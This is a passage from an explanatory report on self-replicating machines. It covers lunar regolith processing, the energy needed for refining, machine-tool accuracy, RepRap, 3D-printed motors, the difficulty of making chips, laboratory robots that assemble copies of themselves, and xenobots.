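Blue Origin is trying to turn lunar soil into finished products. Blue Origin (2023) described a laboratory for every step from regolith to solar cells and aluminium wire. The system, Blue Alchemist, passed its critical design review in September 2025, and SatNews (2025) lists iron, silicon, glass and ceramics among its reactor's products. Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* reports that the process makes silicon pure enough for efficient solar cells. The company planned a test on Earth for 2026 in which simulated regolith would go into large vacuum chambers and, as an engineer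 told Aerospace America, "out of the other end will come a solar cell" that nobody had touched. That would be a big step towards a replicator's power supply, although the system would not be making its own equipment.

In April 2026 Blue Origin announced a smaller system, Air Pioneer, which heise online's *Blue Origin extracts oxygen from regolith* describes as a reactor and a purification unit. Hackaday's *From lunar dust to breathable air* (2026) notes that the company published little about the process and that NASA had worked on the same method before.

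Space Daily's *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025* (2026) reports that a team used concentrated light to release water from real lunar soil, which China's Chang'e-5 mission had brought back, and then used the water in further reactions.

None of these processes has run on the Moon. Vacuum chambers can't reproduce lunar gravity, which is a sixth of Earth's and will make bubbles rise and metal sink more slowly through a melt. Ellery expects the metal and slag to separate anyway. On Mars, a NASA device called MOXIE made 5.4 grams of oxygen in its first hour of operation in 2021, but from carbon dioxide in the air, not from rock, according to Space Daily's *Breathable oxygen has now been produced on the surface of Mars* (2026). Despite Blue Alchemist, NASA plans to bring its lunar power systems from Earth for at least the next decade, according to Moon Monday's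 *Blue origin to hunt for a lunar oasis*.

### How much energy refining takes

Ellery assumes that a 20-tonne factory module needs 2 megawatts of electricity, about what a solar array 100 metres square would supply at 15 per cent efficiency. Suppose that refining takes 100 megajoules per kilogram on average. Aluminium smelters on Earth use about half as much electricity per kilogram, so this leaves some room for leaching and recycling. The materials for one copy then take:

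20,000 kg × 100 MJ/kg ÷ 2 MW = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

The LR-1 test provides a rough check. Its current delivered about 9.5 kilowatts, or 306 megajoules over nine hours. The reactor also made about 2 kilograms of iron if all the oxygen came from iron oxide, or half a kilogram of silicon if it all came from silica. That works out to 150 megajoules per kilogram of iron or 600 megajoules per kilogram of silicon. These figures leave out the external heaters but are still probably higher than a full-size plant would need. Splitting these oxides takes only one or two volts and the reactor ran at 45, so most of the energy became heat, which a larger reactor would retain better.

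NASA's 1980 design would use a nominal 1.7 megawatts over a working year, or about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of the copy it builds, mostly for chemical processing.

| Basis for the estimate | Energy (MJ/kg) | Time for 20 tonnes at 2 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed average | 100 | 12 days |
| LR-1, if the metal was iron | 150 | 18 days |
| NASA's 1980 factory, all work | 540 | 62 days |
| LR-1, if the metal was silicon | 600 | 69 days |
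| Pure silicon, assumed | 1,000 | 116 days |

A solar-powered machine would need a lot of pure silicon. If the cells in Ellery's array were 0.2 millimetres thick, they would contain about 4.7 tonnes of it. At 1,000 megajoules per kilogram, refining that much would take 27 days, more than twice as long as refining everything else in the module at the assumed average.

Carbon could take even more energy to extract, because each kilogram requires heating at least 8 tonnes of soil. Warming that much soil from −20 to 720 °C takes about 5,400 megajoules, or less if the plant uses hot processed soil to warm the next load. Much of this heat could come from sunlight, which mirrors or lenses can concentrate without electricity.

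These estimates suggest that 2 megawatts could refine the materials for a copy in weeks or months. It is less clear whether a 20-tonne module could hold enough equipment to use that power. Two megawatts would run about 210 reactors like LR-1, which leaves 95 kilograms for each reactor and its share of the equipment that digs, makes parts and assembles them. The module would need reactors that produce much more material for their weight.

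The Moon's two-week night also interrupts solar power. Twelve days of refining would just fit into one lunar day if the panels turned to follow the Sun, but any molten rock or salt would freeze at nightfall, and LR-1 took two days to heat up. The long night is one reason Ellery prefers nuclear reactors. *A 1,000°C Lunar Microreactor Could Power the Next Era of Moon Bases* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a design by Julius Mercz of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues that would power both a habitat and the extraction of materials. A replicator could bring such a reactor from Earth, but each copy would need another reactor or the means to build one.

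## Turning materials into parts, motors and computer chips

Refining leaves a replicator with bars, powder and wire. It then has to shape them into parts that fit together, and make new shaping machines as well. Accuracy becomes a problem because a machine tool passes its errors on to the parts it makes. If the rail that guides a lathe's cutter is slightly misaligned, the lathe cuts cones instead of cylinders.

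Suppose each new machine is 10 per cent less accurate than the one that made it. If the first works to within 0.1 millimetres, the tenth generation of copies will work to within 0.26 millimetres and the twentieth to within 0.67. Gears would jam and shafts would rattle in their bearings long before the twentieth generation.

### Making accurate machines with less accurate ones

Accuracy can also improve, since today's machine tools descend from much cruder ones. Machinists improved it by testing parts in ways that don't depend on the accuracy of the machine that made them.

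To make a flat surface without a flat one to compare it with, a machinist works on three metal plates at once. The machinist coats one plate with dye, presses it against another and scrapes away the high spots that the dye marks. Two plates aren't enough, because a plate with a bulge fits perfectly against one with a matching hollow. Call the heights of the bulges a, b and c, with a negative number for a hollow. If every pair of plates fits, then:

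a + b = 0, b + c = 0, a + c = 0

The first two equations make a equal to c, and the third then makes both zero, so all three plates are flat. Turning the plates between fittings also removes twists. The engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted this method in Britain from 1840, and machinists used the finished plates to check the rails of new lathes.

A lathe cuts a screw thread by using another screw to move the cutter along, so the new thread copies that screw's errors. To even out the new thread, a machinist can run a long nut filled with abrasive paste up and down it. The nut touches many turns at once and grinds down those out of line with the rest. In the 1880s the physicist Henry Rowland ground a screw this way for a machine that ruled thousands of evenly spaced lines per centimetre.

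A robot could do the same work with dye, abrasive, a scraper, and a camera or touch probe to find where two surfaces meet. Computer control can also shorten the work, because a machine that has measured the errors in its own screw can correct for them in software.

Size is harder to get right than shape, because comparing plates with one another shows whether they are flat but not how long a millimetre is. If a replicator's millimetre drifted, its parts could still fit one another but not imported bearings and chips. Each copy therefore needs a length standard. It also needs a workshop with a steady temperature, because a metre of steel grows by about 0.012 millimetres for each degree it warms, and the Moon's surface near the equator warms by more than 200 degrees between night and day.

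### RepRap, the printer that makes some of its own parts

The best-known partial replicator is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began developing in 2004. It melts a plastic filament and lays it down in layers, with a positioning accuracy of 0.1 millimetres. Bowyer chose printing partly because it takes very little force. A milling machine needs a massive cast base to withstand cutting forces and vibration, which would be hard to copy.

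On 29 May 2008, a RepRap whose plastic parts had come from another RepRap made its own first part, a belt tensioner. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, report that the child worked just as well as its parent. Accuracy didn't decline, because the builder could tune the child with adjusting screws and check the result with digital callipers, which were not part of the machine. They suggest that a RepRap could calibrate itself with light waves, but call this "a heroic effort to overcome a simple externality". For a replicator on the Moon, measuring tools would also have to be made or imported.

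RepRap prints the plastic brackets, gears and other fittings that hold it together. It doesn't print its steel rods, bolts, belts, motors, wiring or electronics, and a person has to assemble it.

According to Jones and colleagues, RepRap makes 48 per cent of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners are 73 per cent of all the parts, and including them lowers the share to 13 per cent. The second version of the printer weighs 7 kilograms and has 1,110 millilitres of printed parts. In PLA, a common printing plastic made from plants, those parts would weigh at most 1.4 kilograms, or a fifth of the machine's mass.

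Some users raised the share by count to 57 per cent by replacing the ball bearings with plain ones. The RepRap website gives 70 per cent. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) projected 94 per cent for a printer with three more tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic. The remaining 6 per cent would include motors and some of the electronics, which Sells did not expect a RepRap to print until the far future. These figures exclude the work of making the filament.

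Four RepRap machines existed at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 two and a half years later. That total includes related printers that can make RepRap parts but few of their own. Bowyer told Prusa Research, a printer company, that the project is "finished in the sense that it's out in the world", with hundreds of designs and many commercial printers based on it.

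Most people who want a printer now have little reason to copy one. According to Hackaday's *Josef Prusa Warns Open Hardware 3D Printing Is Dead* (2025), a printer that calibrates itself and prints in several colours costs what an entry-level machine used to. Prusa, who runs the company of the same name, believes that the open sharing of hardware designs, which RepRap relied on, is dead in desktop printing. RepRap succeeded mainly as a design that people and companies could build on, but it did not lead to printers that make most of their own parts.

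### Printing an electric motor

Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Ottawa has concentrated on motors, which RepRap builders have to buy. Ellery reasons that any robot is an arrangement of motors with sensors and controllers, so a printer that could make all three could make diggers, lathes and more printers.

Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, describe a working motor in which every part came from some form of 3D printing:

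| Part | Material | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket, shaft, bearings and bolts | PLA | Desktop printer |
| Rotor core and magnet holder | PLA mixed with iron powder | Desktop printer |
| Permanent magnets | Neodymium-iron-boron powder in nylon | Large printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then a pulse of current to magnetise them |
| Coils | Copper foil coated with silicone | Computer-controlled cutter, then winding by hand |

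The team started from commercial filament and copper foil and assembled the motor by hand. The motor reached only 700 revolutions per minute, and they judged it too weak for practical use.

The coils were the main cause. Current turns a motor's coils into magnets, which push against the permanent magnets and turn the rotor. For a given current, the turning force is proportional to the number of turns in each coil. Thin strips of foil broke during winding, so the team used ribbons 5 millimetres wide and managed only 17 turns per pole. One of their earlier rotors had 95 turns of ordinary wire per pole, which would give about 5.6 times the force if everything else were equal.

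To test the other parts separately, the team built a motor with a printed core, printed magnets and ordinary wire, matching the dimensions and coils of a commercial motor. It ran at 54 per cent of the commercial motor's speed. A version with a printed core and the commercial magnets ran faster than the commercial motor. The printed core therefore worked well, and the printed magnets were the weaker part.

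The team had also tried printing coils from plastic filled with copper. These developed hot spots at 3.4 volts and would have melted at the 12 volts the motor needs. Ellery and colleagues suggest drawing metal into wire through a series of dies, as factories already do. A replicator could do this with aluminium, but it would need the dies and a machine to wind the coils.

Another of the group's motors, like the motors in Ellery's lunar design, has no permanent magnets. It uses coils in both the rotor and the fixed part around it. A printer made everything except the steel shaft and the copper coils, which a modified lathe wound automatically. The motor was strong enough to close a hinged panel through a printed gear. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, considers this type too bulky for small joints, but it still looks like the better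 choice for most of a lunar replicator's motors because it needs no rare-earth elements.

#### Newer printed motors and coils

Ellery's group used three kinds of printing for one motor. Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García (2026), in *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi-Material Extrusion*, made one with a single printer and five materials. MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* reports that the printer has four extruders and made the motor in about three hours from 50 cents' worth of material. The team then assembled the parts and magnetised the magnets.

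Their motor moves back and forth by at most 0.318 millimetres instead of turning. Its coils produced a magnetic field of 2 millitesla, while ordinary motors use fields of several hundred millitesla. The team still plans to print a rotary motor.

Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues (2025), in *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, made better coils by printing with solder paste and then heating it. The resulting material conducts 242 times better than the commercial material used in earlier printed coils, though about 14 times worse than copper. When they switched on a printed coil, it threw an iron core upwards with 108 microjoules of energy, compared with 99 for a coil of the same shape wound from solder wire. Solder wire conducts about nine times worse than copper, so the test doesn't show that printed coils match ordinary copper ones.

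Minnick and colleagues used conventional magnets in their rotary motor, although they describe their printer as able to make its "complete electromechanical ecosystem". They made other magnets by injecting a mixture of iron oxide and glue into printed shells. The strongest batch averaged about 6 millitesla, less than a tenth of the 71 millitesla that Cañada and colleagues got from theirs.

All of these projects start with refined powders, pastes or plastics, and none of the printers can make a copy of itself. Ellery's group is building a printer that would combine metal and plastic, with a milling head to finish rough surfaces. The plastic is a silicone that withstands 400 to 450 °C, and an aluminium-zinc alloy melts at about 400 °C, so the printer could lay molten metal directly onto the plastic. That would make it easier to print a motor in one piece. Both materials are on Ellery's list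 for the Moon, although the silicone needs carbon, which is scarce there.

### Why chips are the hardest part

A computer chip needs much purer materials and more precise manufacturing than a motor, which can work with impure iron and parts that are a tenth of a millimetre out. Chip makers turn silicon into transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, by adding traces of elements such as boron or phosphorus. They often add less than one atom per million, so accidental impurities have to be much rarer. Silicon from an ordinary furnace is about 99 per cent pure, while chip makers use silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion.

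They then build up the circuit in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Each layer takes several steps:

1. Coat the wafer with a film that reacts to light.
2. Project a pattern onto the film. This is lithography.
3. Wash away the parts of the film that the light has changed.
4. Etch the exposed areas, add other elements to them or cover them with metal.
5. Strip off the remaining film and clean the wafer.

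Making an advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps, and a fault at any of them can ruin it. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of the chips will work. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only about one in 23,000 will. If a simple chip takes 50 steps, 61 per cent will work even at the 99 per cent rate.

Lithography determines how small the transistors can be. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine weighs more than 150 tonnes, which is more than the entire seed in NASA's 1980 lunar design. It contains around 100,000 parts from a worldwide network of suppliers, and a replicator with full closure would have to make every part itself. The replicator would also need the light-sensitive film, very pure gases and acids, and equipment for every other step.

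The replicator also can't use a smaller-scale process from chip developers. *Heterogenous v. homogenous manufacturing* points out that even an experimental chip has to go through the same costly process as a mass-produced one.

### Doing without an advanced chip factory

#### Ship the chips from Earth

Importing chips would add very little to the cargo. If a 20-tonne factory module used 200 controller boards of 50 grams each, the boards would weigh 10 kilograms, or 0.05% of the module's mass. Importing chips would also avoid the hardest manufacturing problem. But every new copy of the replicator would depend on supplies from Earth, so replication would stop if the shipments stopped.

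#### Make older, larger transistors

Intel's first processor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, with features as small as 10 micrometres. Chips like this need less precise lithography and fewer steps than modern ones. Sam Zeloof, working in a garage in New Jersey, made a chip with six transistors in 2018 and one with 100 in 2021. The second chip's features were about the same size as those in Intel's processor, but Zeloof bought wafers that a factory had already coated with the most delicate layers. He later co-founded a company, Atomic Semi, to build small chip factories.

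A Japanese project called Minimal Fab has built a production line from machines about 30 centimetres wide. The line uses wafers half an inch across and moves them in sealed capsules, so it doesn't need a clean room. It has produced working transistors and simple circuits. This is good evidence that chip making can shrink if the maker accepts old-fashioned chips and low output. But like Zeloof, the project relies on the chip industry for wafers and chemicals.

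Larger transistors also limit what a replicator can compute. A cheap modern controller chip might cover 10 square millimetres, with features of about 0.1 micrometres. With features of 10 micrometres, the same circuit would be 100 times as long and as wide, covering a tenth of a square metre. It would also be slower and use more power.

This could still be enough for simple control. The Apollo guidance computer, which helped astronauts navigate to the Moon, weighed about 32 kilograms and used about 2,800 logic chips. Each chip had six transistors, the same number as Zeloof's first chip. A robot that has to recognise a broken part from a camera image needs far more computing power.

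#### Use vacuum tubes

In *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*, Ellery says that making solid-state electronics, such as silicon chips, on the Moon would be "virtually impossible", and proposes vacuum tubes instead. A vacuum tube controls a current by passing electrons through a vacuum. It needs only a few materials, mainly tungsten, nickel, glass and Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt.

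A computer built from vacuum tubes would be large. The Apollo computer's logic chips contained about 16,800 transistors in total. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had a similar number of tubes, about 17,500. It used 150 kilowatts and weighed 27 tonnes, more than Ellery's whole 20-tonne module. Smaller tubes would help. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) also proposes analogue neural networks, circuits that compute with continuously varying voltages and could need fewer tubes. Ellery's group has steered a small rover with a trial network, but as of 2022 it had not printed the tubes.

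#### Design machines that need little computing

A machine that repeats the same movements may not need a processor. Minnick and colleagues adapted the piano roll, a strip of paper whose holes determine which notes a mechanical piano plays. Their version is a printed plastic strip that moves through a reader at a steady speed. Holes in the strip close printed switches, which set the direction and speed of each motor. The team has controlled a motor's direction this way and designed a strip to run a whole printer.

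Speed control wastes power because it sends the current through resistors. In the basic circuit, when a motor runs at half speed, the resistors waste as much power as the motor uses. The strip also keeps playing whatever happens, so the machine can't detect that a part has slipped.

Storing a replicator's full description in these mechanical memories would be impractical. The densest one that works holds 1,639 bits per gram, so the 272-billion-bit description of NASA's 1980 lunar factory would need 166 tonnes of plastic, more than the factory itself would weigh.

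Importing chips is the best of these options for a first replicator. Printed switches or home-made transistors could do simple jobs, such as turning heaters on and off, while imported chips handle vision and planning. The replicator would then need fewer imports without having to copy a modern chip factory.

### How close each kind of part is

Of the parts below, wire and solar cells have come closest to being made from raw material. Blue Origin has reported making both from simulated lunar soil.

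| Part | Closest demonstration | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Small amounts of metal from simulated lunar soil | Shaping the metal into beams |
| Bearings | Plain plastic bearings that Ellery and colleagues printed | Local feedstock, and harder bearings for heavy loads |
| Magnets | Weak iron oxide magnets that Minnick and colleagues moulded | Local iron oxide and binder, and a stronger field |
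| Wire | Blue Origin's wire from simulated lunar soil | Insulating the wire and winding it into motor coils |
| Insulation | Silicone coating on the copper coils of Ellery and colleagues | Silicone or glass insulation made from lunar material |
| Solar cells | Blue Origin's cells from simulated lunar soil | Equipment that the replicator can copy |
| Sensors | Printed switches that Minnick and colleagues used to read a plastic strip | Local conductive material, and anything as capable as a camera |
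| Chips | Zeloof's 100-transistor chip, on a factory-made wafer | Locally made wafers and chemicals, and far more transistors |

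## Laboratory machines that assemble copies of themselves

RepRap makes some of its own parts but needs a person to assemble them. Since the 1950s, researchers have also built machines that assemble copies of themselves but can't make any of the parts, so their closure by mass is zero. These machines are still the best evidence on whether a machine can handle the assembly step, though some of them had a lot of help.

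In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a replicator needs from its surroundings, which could include energy, instructions, tools and finished parts. According to *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of the history that covers von Neumann and Barricelli, Zuse thought a replicator was more independent if it needed only a simpler frame. He started building the SRS72, an assembly machine made from standard parts, but gave up in 1974, apparently before it worked.

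### Shaken blocks and model trains

The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son, the physicist Roger Penrose, described the first known physical replicator in 1957. It used two kinds of block, A and B, cut from plywood or hard rubber. The blocks sat in a channel where they could slide but not pass each other. Shaking the channel made single blocks collide without linking. But if the channel already held one linked pair, the pair tilted the blocks that hit it, and they hooked together into another pair. Each new pair had the same order as the original, either AB or BA.

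The blocks had no motors, sensors or program. Shaking supplied the energy and brought them together, the channel kept them in line, and copying stopped when the single blocks ran out. Freitas and Merkle report that Edward Moore, who had proposed the artificial living plants, built a set of blocks and found that it worked reasonably well.

Lionel Penrose later designed a version that could move about on a flat surface. The seed was two linked columns of blocks. When a third column joined, it released one of the two hooks holding the seed together and set a catch that allowed only one more column to join. The fourth column released the other hook, and the group split into two pairs, each with one old column and one new one.

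Homer Jacobson of Brooklyn College built an electrical replicator in 1958. He first imagined a machine that would fetch parts from a sort of junkyard, but it would have needed a motor able to pick up another motor like itself and put it down accurately. He avoided this problem by using toy locomotives as parts, since they could move themselves.

Two types of locomotive, heads and tails, circulated on a loop of track with several sidings. Jacobson parked one head and one tail together on a siding as the seed. When the head sensed another head coming, it signalled to its tail to switch the points, which sent that head onto the next siding. The pair then diverted a passing tail in the same way to complete the copy.

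The first pair then switched off and the second began copying. The number of pairs therefore grew by only one per cycle, reaching 11 after ten cycles, whereas doubling would give 1,024. Copying continued until the loose cars or empty sidings ran out, or something went wrong.

Much of the assembly mechanism was in the track, which held the spacers, end stops and motor cut-offs. Each head already carried the assembly instructions, so the machine didn't have to copy a description of itself, a step von Neumann's scheme requires. Jacobson designed a three-car version that would punch its plan onto a blank card in another car, but apparently never built it. He described his models as "simple assemblies of complex parts", unlike living things, which he called complex assemblies of simple parts (*From Idea to Reality*).

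### Robots made from a few subsystems

In 2002, Gregory Chirikjian's students at Johns Hopkins University had one semester to build robots that could assemble copies of themselves. The rules encouraged designs with many simple subsystems. The students built the robots mainly from LEGO kits and drove them by remote control in a walled arena of one square metre.

Freitas and Merkle describe four of the designs, which had three to five subsystems each. One robot used a wedge on the ceiling of a tunnel to force a connector into place. Another squeezed the parts together by pushing them against the arena wall. In a third, one subsystem began working before the copy was complete and helped finish it.

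The group's later robots relied less on people. Some were fully autonomous and carried microprocessors. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes self-replication without a computer. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) presents a robot that assembled six subsystems into an exact working copy of itself in "partially structured" surroundings, which the team had arranged to make the job easier.

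This work shows that a simple robot can do the assembly if people first make the subsystems and prepare the workplace. Jacobson's trains would not meet Chirikjian and Suthakorn's requirement that the parts be passive, because the cars drove themselves into place.

### Robots made from identical modules

#### The Cornell cubes

In 2005 a team at Cornell University led by Hod Lipson built a robot from four identical cubes stacked in a tower. A diagonal cut divides each cube into two halves that can swivel against each other, so the tower can bend over, pick up a new cube and set it down elsewhere. Zykov and colleagues (2005) report in *Robotics* that the robot made a four-cube copy in about two and a half minutes. People helped only by placing new cubes at two feeding points.

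The robot still depended heavily on outside inputs. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, each cube contained a microprocessor with step-by-step instructions for the whole procedure, and plates in the floor supplied power. The parent also needed help from its unfinished copy, presumably because it couldn't reach the top of a tower as tall as itself. Lipson said that more complex shapes were possible in principle, but that robots with more cubes would raise practical difficulties.

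The researchers wrote that their machines showed mechanical self-reproduction to be "possible and not unique to biology", as quoted in innovations-report's *Simple but seminal*. The Penroses' blocks had arguably shown that already, but the Cornell robot improved on them by moving the parts itself, under its own control.

A separate team at MIT made small electronic blocks with hooks that could open and close. A chain of these blocks in a particular order could build a matching chain from blocks that arrived at random. A replicator that salvaged parts from worn-out machines would need this ability to work with randomly arriving parts, though one in a tidy factory might not.

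#### MIT's assemblers

In 2022 another MIT team, led by Neil Gershenfeld, built robots from the same kind of block that the robots assemble into other structures. The blocks, called voxels, are light frames that pass power and data to their neighbours. A robot is a short chain of voxels with motors in its joints. It crawls over the structure like an inchworm, carrying a new voxel at one end.

Because the robots and structures are made of the same parts, a robot can add a voxel to the structure or use it to start another robot. This improves on the Cornell cubes, which could only copy themselves. The team also wrote software to calculate when building more robots, or larger ones, would finish a job sooner. But the team tested large swarms only in simulation, and Gershenfeld said a fully autonomous system was still years away.

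#### Robot metabolism

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that grow by taking in new modules (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). Each module, called a Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end turns freely, so links can join at many angles.

The experiment started with six separate links on a sloping surface. Three formed a triangle and the other three formed a star, and the two shapes then joined. The resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster on a downhill slope.

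The team's definition of robot metabolism allows a robot to receive energy and parts, but no physical help except from robots made of the same parts. It does allow outside steering, and in these experiments a person controlled the links from a keyboard. Even with a person in control, folding into a tetrahedron was difficult. The team made 37 attempts, during which they moved the obstacle and flattened the carpet. After the final change, the first tetrahedron took six attempts.

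Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the links moved at random. The flat six-link shape appeared in 44 per cent of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. The team argues that a tetrahedron would have appeared eventually, so links could grow even by acting randomly. That may be true, but since none appeared in 2,000 runs, the chance is probably below about 0.15 per cent per run.

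The robots came closest to replication when one helped to build another. A seven-link robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a corner of a flat arrangement of six links until they could close into a tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes. After 61 trials with various set-ups, the final arrangement worked three times in ten. The new robot had only six links, so it would have needed to pick up a seventh to be a full copy.

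The team also showed a simple repair. When a link's battery runs low, the link pulls in its magnets and drops off. The robot dropped its walking stick this way and picked up a replacement, though a person was again steering it.

#### Robotic budding

In October 2026, Lipson's group reported complete copies in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each module had two motorised joints and magnets at both ends. The group built a three-module robot called a trilobite and a five-module robot called a seal.

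The seal copied itself in three stages:

1. Collect. It moved to five spare modules in turn, and each attached magnetically. The combined body then had ten modules.
2. Fold. The five new modules, which had been lying flat, folded into the shape of a seal.
3. Separate. The two halves pulled against each other until the magnets between them let go.

The parent kept its original five modules and the copy consisted entirely of new ones, so the team compares the process to budding. The copy could then move and turn independently. The trilobite copied itself in the same way with three modules.

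A person chose every step and turn during collection and judged by eye whether each module had attached. Only separation followed a stored program. The team reported one success for each shape and hadn't tested whether a copy could make another copy. They plan to replace the operator with sensors and automatic control.

### Frog cells that gather other cells

Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells. For *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from frog embryos and let them stick together in salt water. They formed balls of about 3,000 cells, and each ball grew tiny beating hairs that let it swim.

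The team put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into new swimming balls. When the team left loose cells in a dish without parents, no offspring formed, so the parents' movement was causing the offspring to form.

People then moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Each round took about a week. Four of five trials produced one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two. The offspring became smaller and fewer each time, until they were too small to swim. Even tripling the density of loose cells left the offspring about the same size.

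Changing the parents' shape worked better. The team used a program that tested shapes in simulation, then kept and altered those that lasted the most generations. The best shape the team could make was a C, whose opening catches loose cells. When they shaped real clumps into Cs, the average rose from 1.2 generations to three, with a maximum of four.

However, the C-shaped parents had round offspring. The instructions for the better shape were only in the researchers' computer, so the parents couldn't pass them on. People would have to sculpt each new generation to keep the improvement.

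The researchers disagree about what a xenobot is. In the definitions collected in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues), Michael Levin calls it a "proto-organism", while Douglas Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" as nontechnical. Xenobots don't count as replicators built outside biology, because frogs made all the cells. Later work produced swimming clumps of adult human cells, but these build themselves from seed cells (*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*), so no parent has to gather the cells.

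### Measuring how much a machine was given

Chirikjian, who reviewed physical replicators with Matthew Moses in 2020, has proposed two ways to judge them. One compares the finished machine with its parts, and the other measures how disordered the parts are at the start.

| Machine | Parts in a copy | Where the parts were | What controlled assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks, first version | 2 | Loose in a channel | The shapes of the blocks |
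| Jacobson's trains | 2 | Circulating on a track | Circuits in the cars |
| Student robots, 2002 | 3–5 | In a small arena | A person |
| Cornell cubes | 4 | At two feeding points | Programs in the cubes |
| Robotic budding | 3 or 5 | Scattered around the parent | A person |
| Xenobots | About 3,000 cells | Loose in a dish | The cells' own behaviour |

#### Complexity of the parts

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, defines the degree of self-replication as:

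D = complexity of the whole machine / complexity of a supplied part

If the parts differ, Chirikjian recommends using the most complex one. Complexity could mean the number of pieces, the energy needed to make something, or the length of the program that controls its manufacture.

Counting pieces is the simplest way to measure complexity. If each Cornell cube has c pieces, the four-cube robot has 4c, so D = 4c/c = 4. A machine made of n identical modules scores n, however complicated the modules are. The student robots would score less than their number of subsystems, because the controller was probably much more complex than the other subsystems.

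Chirikjian suggests that robots so far might score in the tens or hundreds, and a bacterium in the millions if its parts are small molecules. The figure for robots seems high for a tower of four cubes, but it could be right if assembly adds complexity, as Chirikjian thinks it can. Gears assembled into a gearbox, for example, can do things that loose gears can't.

A xenobot of 3,000 cells would score about 3,000, far more than any of the robots, and even the smallest viable pile would score 50. But each cell contains a complete set of frog genes and the machinery to use them, so it is much more complex than a Cornell cube. The score is a ratio, so it can be high even when the supplied parts are extremely complex.

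The measure also gives a low score to a replicator that imports its chips. The 20-tonne factory module, for example, has 200 imported controller boards. If every transistor counts as a piece, nearly all the module's complexity is in the boards, and D is only about 200, even though the boards are a tiny part of its mass. Chirikjian still recommends supplying such parts from outside, partly because a machine that depends on them can't multiply out of control. A low degree therefore shows that much of the manufacturing happens elsewhere, but the machine may still be useful.

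#### Disorder of the parts

It is easier to assemble parts that are always in the same place than parts that could be anywhere. Chirikjian measures this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible arrangement, and the sum covers all of them. If N arrangements are equally likely, H is log₂ N bits. A cube that always waits at the same feeding point in the same position has one arrangement, so its entropy is zero. If a module could lie on any of 100 floor squares and face any of four directions, it has 400 arrangements and an entropy of about 8.6 bits.

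Either end of a budding module can attach to another module, so turning it around makes no difference. This symmetry halves the number of arrangements to 200 and reduces the information needed by one bit per module.

The Cornell robot worked without an operator but had its cubes delivered to fixed places. The budding robots collected scattered modules, but only with a person steering them. Better cameras and control software could plausibly let a robot collect scattered modules without an operator, since finding a module on a floor and driving to it is fairly ordinary for a modern robot, though attaching modules reliably may be harder.

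### Who makes the modules

Assembly from prepared modules works on a small scale, but none of these machines made any of its own modules. A budding module contains two servomotors, a battery, a microcontroller and ten neodymium magnets, which include most of the parts that are hardest for a replicator to make. A Truss Link also uses bought components. The materials for one link cost more than $200, and those for a seven-link robot cost over $1,400.

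*Evolution of Things* (2011) makes the same distinction. Robots can copy an assembly if they have a reserve of modules, but replication of the modules themselves "remains so far unsolved, even in principle". "Even in principle" is too strong, given von Neumann's proof and the example of living cells, but robots still have not replicated their own modules.

A natural next step would be a robot that assembles its modules from motors, magnets and circuit boards. People would have to supply less, but the robot would have to perform many more operations successfully. If a five-module robot attaches each module correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will complete about 95 per cent of its copies. If each module consisted of 100 pieces and the robot fitted each of the 500 pieces with the same reliability, it would complete fewer than 1 per cent, unless it could detect and correct its mistakes.

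## Running and repairing a factory without people

Once a replicator has assembled its machines, it has to keep them running for years. It must supply them with material, set them up for different parts, and find and repair faults. Some factories on Earth already run with few workers, and the jobs people still do there are a good guide to what a replicator's machines would have to take over.

### What people still do in automated factories

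The Japanese company FANUC uses robots to make more industrial robots. It began running machine tools unattended at night in 1980. By 2002, its groups of machine tools and robots could work for 30 days without people, according to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company was making about 8,000 robots a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

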